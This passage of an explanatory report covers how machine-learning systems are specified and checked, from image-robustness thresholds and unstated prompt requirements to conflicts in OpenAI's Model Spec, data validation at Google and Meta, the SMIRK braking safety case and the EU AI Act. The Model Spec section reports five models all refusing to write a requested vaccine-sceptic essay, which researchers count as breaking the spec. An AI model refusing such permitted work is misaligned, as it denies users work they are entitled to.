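
Δ = 1 − VIF

with Δ set to 0 for alterations that people cannot see or that improve the picture. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. The researchers altered the images in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes of contrast, and found the value of Δ at which people's performance dropped by a statistically detectable amount.

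These thresholds lead to two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires a model to be at least as accurate on images altered up to the threshold as it is on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the model to keep its original answers on those altered images as often as it does when the alteration is minimal, and checking this needs no labels. A model can meet one requirement and fail the other. In the paper's small example, a model is right about one of three original photographs and two of six brightened copies, so its accuracy has not fallen. But it fails the second requirement because it changes its answer on one of the six copies and on none of the three least altered.

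None of the 13 image-recognition models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but this result overstates their shortcomings. Under added visual noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The check was also strict. The entire margin of error had to lie on the passing side, so a model whose accuracy did not change at all would usually have failed, whereas the human thresholds allowed for drops too small to detect. Some models did have serious gaps, and one lost eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

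The thresholds apply only to images like those tested. For frost, people's accuracy held steady up to a Δ of 0.84 on photographs from ImageNet, but only up to 0.61 on the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, another standard collection. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras. It would also have to decide whether recognizing a car as well as a person does at a glimpse is enough for safe driving, which the experiment does not address.

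### What a prompt leaves unsaid

Most requirements for a language model can't be measured by testing what people perceive in a fifth of a second. A developer building a travel adviser may write a prompt that covers tone and budget but not visas, although a traveller refused entry at the border would consider that a serious omission. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models meet such unstated requirements anyway.

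They assembled 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. They took some from published prompts and generated the rest with a language model, based on either hypothetical failures or real outputs. Human annotators selected the ones they thought important. The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, ran them on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini, and used short programs or another language model to check every output against all 20.

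In 41.1% of cases, the models' outputs satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather when it might affect an activity. These rates depend on the list of requirements as well as the models. On two further tasks, the overall rate was 25.1%.

Models also met unstated requirements less consistently. When the rest of the prompt changed, success on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as on a stated one. When a newer model version replaced an older one, the success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write product descriptions that readers could skim. This resembles underspecification in trained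 models, except that the behaviour varies with the prompt's wording or the model's version instead of the random seed.

Stating every requirement in the prompt can make a model follow each one less reliably. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but when a prompt stated 19 together, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models just missed others. Models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the drop may be a different size now. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping a full list of requirements for testing and including in the prompt only those that the current model would otherwise miss. An automatic search for the best subset raised performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

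That still requires someone to think of the visa. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must read to have a 95% chance of noticing a missing requirement:

N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that a given output reveals the problem. If a requirement matters for 20% of inputs and the model violates it in half of those cases, p is 0.1 and N is about 29, assuming the developer recognises every violation. For a violation that appears in one output in a thousand, N is about 3,000, and the developer would have to start again after each update.

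### Conflicts in a written specification

Developers of large language models write down much more than a travel company does. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document on how its models should behave, from following instructions to handling dangerous requests. Many of its principles are too loose to be specifications in the strict sense, because two careful readers could disagree about whether an output complies.

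*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for weak points in model specifications. Language models wrote more than 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflict. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured the disagreement. This is cross-referencing, used to test the document that the models are supposed to follow.

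The researchers then had three language models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, and took the majority verdict. They counted the requests for which all five answers violated the document or were at best ambiguous. These made up 1.1% of a random sample and 5.1% of a sample where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate was 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement and 9.7% at the highest.

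If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. The researchers found such cases among requests that might serve either research or harm, where helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the instruction to assume good intentions. But even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one answer passed in about 90% of cases, so disagreement is mainly useful for choosing which cases to examine. The judges' verdicts were also uncertain, since any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, often because they read the same principle differently.

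Models can disagree without any of them violating the document. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every answer. The document doesn't specify which response is better, which may be a gap or a deliberate choice to leave models some freedom. Models can also agree with each other and all violate the document. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers consider a breach of the document's instruction to present any point of view on request.

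*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders don't know which version of a specification a model was trained on. Models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and a real contradiction stays hidden if they all resolve it the same way. OpenAI presents its document as a "north star" towards which it keeps adjusting its systems, rather than as a description of their current behaviour (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

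Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text directly. They divided the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and asked a language model to find situations in which two rules apply and no response can satisfy both. It had to describe a concrete case and show that nothing else in the document settled the conflict. Of the 13 conflicts it reported, the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error, and wants only code in reply. Under one rule, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. Under another, the code it provides should normally run. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. Each rule is reasonable by itself, so the developers will have to decide which one matters more to people who ask for comments.

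## Can checking the data show that the right system was built?

Vogelsang and Borg wanted training data to have specified and validated requirements, as code does. Engineers have approached this in two ways. Google and Meta start with the data they already collect, describe what it normally looks like, and raise an alert when new data differ. Safety engineers start with what the system must achieve and work out what data that requires. The checking software can be the same in both cases, but a passed check shows that new data resemble past data in the first case, and that the data meet requirements derived from the system's goals in the second.

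### Checking new data against old data at Google

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a kind of bug that ordinary software tests can miss. A model uses an integer from another server. After an engineer reorganises the code that handles live requests, some requests fail to reach that server and get the value −1 instead. Because −1 is a valid integer, nothing crashes, but the model gives worse predictions for those requests. The next model trains on logged requests, so the bad values soon enter the training data too.

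To catch such errors, Google's system uses a schema, which lists the features (input values) that a data set should contain. For each feature, the schema can state the type (such as whole number or text), how many values it holds, which values are allowed, and the share of examples in which it must appear. The software proposes a schema from past data, and engineers edit it. They can also mark a feature as experimental, since a fault there matters less than in a feature that a live product uses.

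The simplest check compares one batch of data with the schema. Another detects training-serving skew, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In one Google team's model for collecting customer feedback in apps, a text feature was in lower case in live requests but had capitals inside the words in the training data. Separate programs had prepared the two sets. The model treated these as different values, and its predictions improved measurably once the team converted the training text to lower case.

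The system also tests the training code by generating synthetic examples that the schema permits and running the code on them. If the code takes the logarithm of a number that the schema allows to be zero, it fails in this test before a zero appears in real data. The failure means that either the code relies on a wrong assumption or the schema is missing a rule.

To compare the values of a feature in two sets of data, Google uses the largest change in the share of any single value:

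d∞(p, q) = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of value i in the two sets. With invented figures for the type of device people use:

| Device | Share in training data | Share in live requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Tablet | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Computer | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The distance is 0.06, so a team that tolerates a change of up to 0.05 would get an alarm. Engineers can choose such a limit without knowing much statistics.

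A chi-squared test, the textbook way to compare two sets of counts, worked badly because it checks whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, and in a huge data set almost any difference is. When the researchers altered 10,000 of 100 million data points (0.01%), the test flagged a difference in 7 of 10 trials. A change that small cannot shift any value's share by more than 0.0001, so d∞ would stay far below any sensible limit.

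The measure can miss a large change that is spread across many values. If a feature has 1,000 equally common values, and half of them vanish while the other half become twice as common, no share changes by more than 0.001. The −1 bug could also escape if it affected only 3% of requests and the limit was 5%. A rule that the number may never be negative would catch the bug at once, but an engineer has to know what the number means to write that rule. Software that inferred the schema after the bug had reached the logs would list −1 as a normal value.

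Hundreds of product teams at Google used the system to check several petabytes of data a day. Zinkevich and colleagues studied more than 700 pipelines (the chains of programs that prepare data and train models) and report that teams caught errors earlier and spent less time debugging. The clearest benefit was in Google Play, the company's app store, where comparing training data with live requests exposed features present in one and missing from the other. Fixing this raised app installs from the store's main page by 2%. This shows that removing such skew can matter commercially, but not whether people wanted the apps they installed.

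### False alarms at Meta

Meta also ran schema checks, but some of its models still went wrong. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) call such checks "necessary but not sufficient" in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*. In a data set with tens of thousands of features, some are almost always broken, and a model can tolerate many of the faults. Meta's engineers needed to know which faults would make the next model worse, so that they could keep that model from replacing the current one.

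Testing the new model on held-out data did not answer this question because, as with the chest scans, the held-out examples are likely to share the flaw. At Meta, a logging fault can introduce such a flaw overnight.

Meta first tried an alert that triggered whenever the share of examples containing a feature fell by more than 30%. It went off so often that engineers silenced it. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took so much effort that they eventually gave up the method.

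Shankar and colleagues then developed GATE, which summarises each day's data with six statistics per feature, including the mean and the share of values present. It measures how far each statistic departs from the past week, groups features that tend to move together, and averages within each group. It raises an alarm if the day's profile is far from even the most similar earlier days. Comparing individual days matters because people behave differently at weekends, so a normal Monday may look abnormal when compared with the previous Sunday or a weekly average.

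The tests of GATE used two Instagram data sets, each covering about a month and at least 20,000 features. A day counted as bad if the model's prediction error rose, its predicted probabilities diverged from actual outcomes, or clicks fell, each by more than a set amount. With alarms sensitive enough to catch 90% of bad days, the best method's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on one data set and 1.3 times on the other. The evidence is thin because a month contains only about five bad days at the lowest rate in the study, 17%.

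GATE also helped engineers trace a drop in performance that had puzzled them for several days. Most of the model's roughly 10,000 features looked abnormal in some way, but the most abnormal group consisted largely of audio features, which pointed to an audio bug.

More recent work has not established how much such checks help overall. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a literature review, treats data requirements as testable obligations. It describes feature stores, which are shared collections of feature definitions that training and live systems both draw on, as a way to prevent skew. The review finds the direction of change well established but its size "insufficiently quantified".

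### Where the expectations come from

Checking new data against a schema inferred from old data shows whether the two are similar. This matters because a model's past test scores are a poor guide to how it will handle different kinds of input. But the old data may have been wrong for the purpose from the start. In the case that Vogelsang and Borg's interviewee described, employees entered whatever their incentive system rewarded. They presumably did so every month, so each new batch would have resembled the last and the check would have found no problem.

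Meta's definition of a bad day comes closer to validation, because it depends on how well the model works in use. But it compares the model's current performance with its recent performance, so a recommender that had always served its users badly would have no bad days as long as its performance stayed the same.

The same software can also check expectations based on what customers need. An engineer could require that 30% of images show fine nights, as in DENSO's example, because customers will drive at night. If only 5% of the existing images do, this rule would reject the collection, but a schema inferred from the collection would accept 5% as normal. A data check helps validate the system only when the expectation comes from customers' needs, and only to the extent that someone has understood those needs.

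### From a braking requirement to data requirements

The most complete public example of starting from the need is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system for a simulated car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which the team built with Swedish companies. They published its code, data and safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and the team built theirs using AMLAS, a University of York method for making such arguments about machine learning.

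The top requirement is that SMIRK shall start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. "If" covers the danger of missing a pedestrian, and "only if" covers ghost braking, where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. The team rated ghost braking slightly less severe than missing a pedestrian but harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but cannot counteract braking the system has started.

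SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds, and a neural network then uses the camera image to determine whether each object is a pedestrian. One of the team's targets for this step was to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Another was that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network should miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

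The 93% target came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team confirmed in a feasibility analysis and later tests that it suited SMIRK. Those checks show that the target is workable. They are weaker evidence that the public would accept the remaining errors, because nobody derived the target from a tolerable number of injuries.

The team also limited where SMIRK is meant to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. It covers a single-lane country road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. From the targets and this domain they wrote 20 requirements on the data, under four headings that cover some of the same ground as Banks and Ashmore's nine areas:

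- **Relevant:** images must show a road in the domain as the car's own camera would see it.
- **Complete:** they must include all distances from 10 to 100 metres, every angle of an upright pedestrian, and people partly out of view.
- **Balanced:** they must represent genders and ages fairly, and include examples without pedestrians.
- **Accurate:** the box that marks a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

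A table then links the requirements on the network to those on the data. Four of its rows, in plain words, are:

| The network must | The data must include |
|---|---|
| identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 m | all paces, angles and distances, partial views, and the effects of known system failures |
| miss no more than 7% within 50 m | every type of pedestrian in the domain |
| locate pedestrians to within 50 cm | all distances, with tight and correct boxes |
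| process at least 10 images a second | nothing in particular |

An engineer who wants to drop the partly hidden pedestrians can use such a table to see which target would lose support. The links record the team's judgement, which reviewers from the partner organisations inspected. The links do not specify how many images of each kind are enough.

The team generated the images in a simulator, with eight human figures crossing or walking along the road in 4,928 scenarios. The simulator supplied each figure's position, so the images had none of the labelling errors that people make. Automated checks confirmed properties such as the spread of distances.

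To judge balance, Borg and colleagues compared the whole data set with Swedish accident statistics. Children and teenagers suffer 27% of pedestrian accidents but 12% of the fatal ones, and child figures make up 12.5% of SMIRK's data. The team had chosen to make the data resemble fatal accidents, but with more women for fairness. If they had chosen all accidents as the standard, the same data would have contained too few children, and analyzing the images could not have shown which standard to use.

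### What SMIRK's tests found

The balance numbers cover the whole data set. The part used to train the network contained two of the male figures and one of the female figures, but no children or construction workers. Engineers from another company ran the final tests on figures new to the network: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker.

SMIRK also has an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training images. The team added it to prevent ghost braking, and the tests show what it cost:

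| Measure | Target | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The first row understates the network's ability, because the team divided by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect network would have scored 96.3%. The network alone found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one.

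With the detector, SMIRK met these three targets but missed the one for five-image sequences. It missed the pedestrian more than once in 2.3% of sequences, while the written requirement allowed this in only 1%. Borg and colleagues counted the target as met because they tested against a looser limit of 3%. Across all distances, the detector added 2,762 missed images, 2,546 of which showed the construction worker. The network had recognised him as a pedestrian, but the detector then rejected him as too unlike the people in the training data. SMIRK still found him in about 96% of images, so the overall rates in the table looked acceptable. But the car must avoid hitting a road worker even if he looks different from the training examples.

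The finished system then drove through 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian in its path. It started braking at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car was travelling at 16 metres a second when a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards it, and it hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. SMIRK had met its requirement, which was to start braking. Judging whether that is good enough is part of validation, and the fix might be a lower speed limit or a longer warning time, with no change to the data.

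The tests for ghost braking are the least convincing. SMIRK never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids that the team sent across the road. But a simulation contains only what someone adds to it, so the network and detector were tested on hardly any of the variety of a real roadside. The tests included no animals, although Borg and colleagues had given animals as an example of what might cause ghost braking. They consider it an open question how to specify non-pedestrian examples in synthetic data, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

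### Why practitioners find training data hard to specify

SMIRK's domain was small enough for its designers to list everything in it, which engineers building systems for real roads cannot do. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, held group interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies that develop driver-assistance or self-driving systems. Participants said they could often work out roughly how accurate a system must be from what it has to do, but found it harder to work out what that meant for the data and its labels. One explained that the requirement passes through several teams, each of which has to translate it, and "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

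Another participant gave image quality as an example. Engineers can measure the sharpness of an image objectively, but a model's performance does not rise in proportion to it, so they cannot easily work out the minimum sharpness needed to meet a performance target. Clients had given other participants clear, well-written requirements that turned out to be impossible to meet with the data the clients supplied.

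A smaller study found similar problems, including outside the car industry. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people, most of them at companies working on cars, telecommunications, industrial cameras and connected devices. Six said they lacked requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One team had to collect data "under varying weather conditions", and the interviewee asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Safety standards gave little help. One interviewee said the main standard for car electronics sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but only prescribes a process for software.

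These interviews explain why teams fall back on data they already have, but teams can still write useful requirements on data, and Heyn and colleagues give an example. If a model needs images of a certain minimum brightness, engineers can require this of the training data and also build a runtime monitor, a program that raises an alarm when the camera's images become too dark. The monitor then checks live data against a limit that came from the model's task. Monitors have drawbacks, though. One interviewee observed that passing a model's answers through a second check reduces the number of correct detections, as happened with SMIRK's construction worker.

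### What the EU AI Act asks of data

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will set legal requirements for the data used to develop systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 10, the data sets for training, validation (in the machine-learning sense) and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. The article ties these qualities to the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the particular places and settings where people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires.

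Under Article 10, developers must, among other things, consider where the data came from, state what they assume the data measure, look for harmful biases and identify gaps. A schema inferred from past batches could help find errors but could not show that the data represent the people a system will affect. The article gives no numbers, so developers will face the same questions about variety and completeness as the engineers in the interviews. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

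The Act originally set deadlines of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, developers do not yet have to comply with Article 10.
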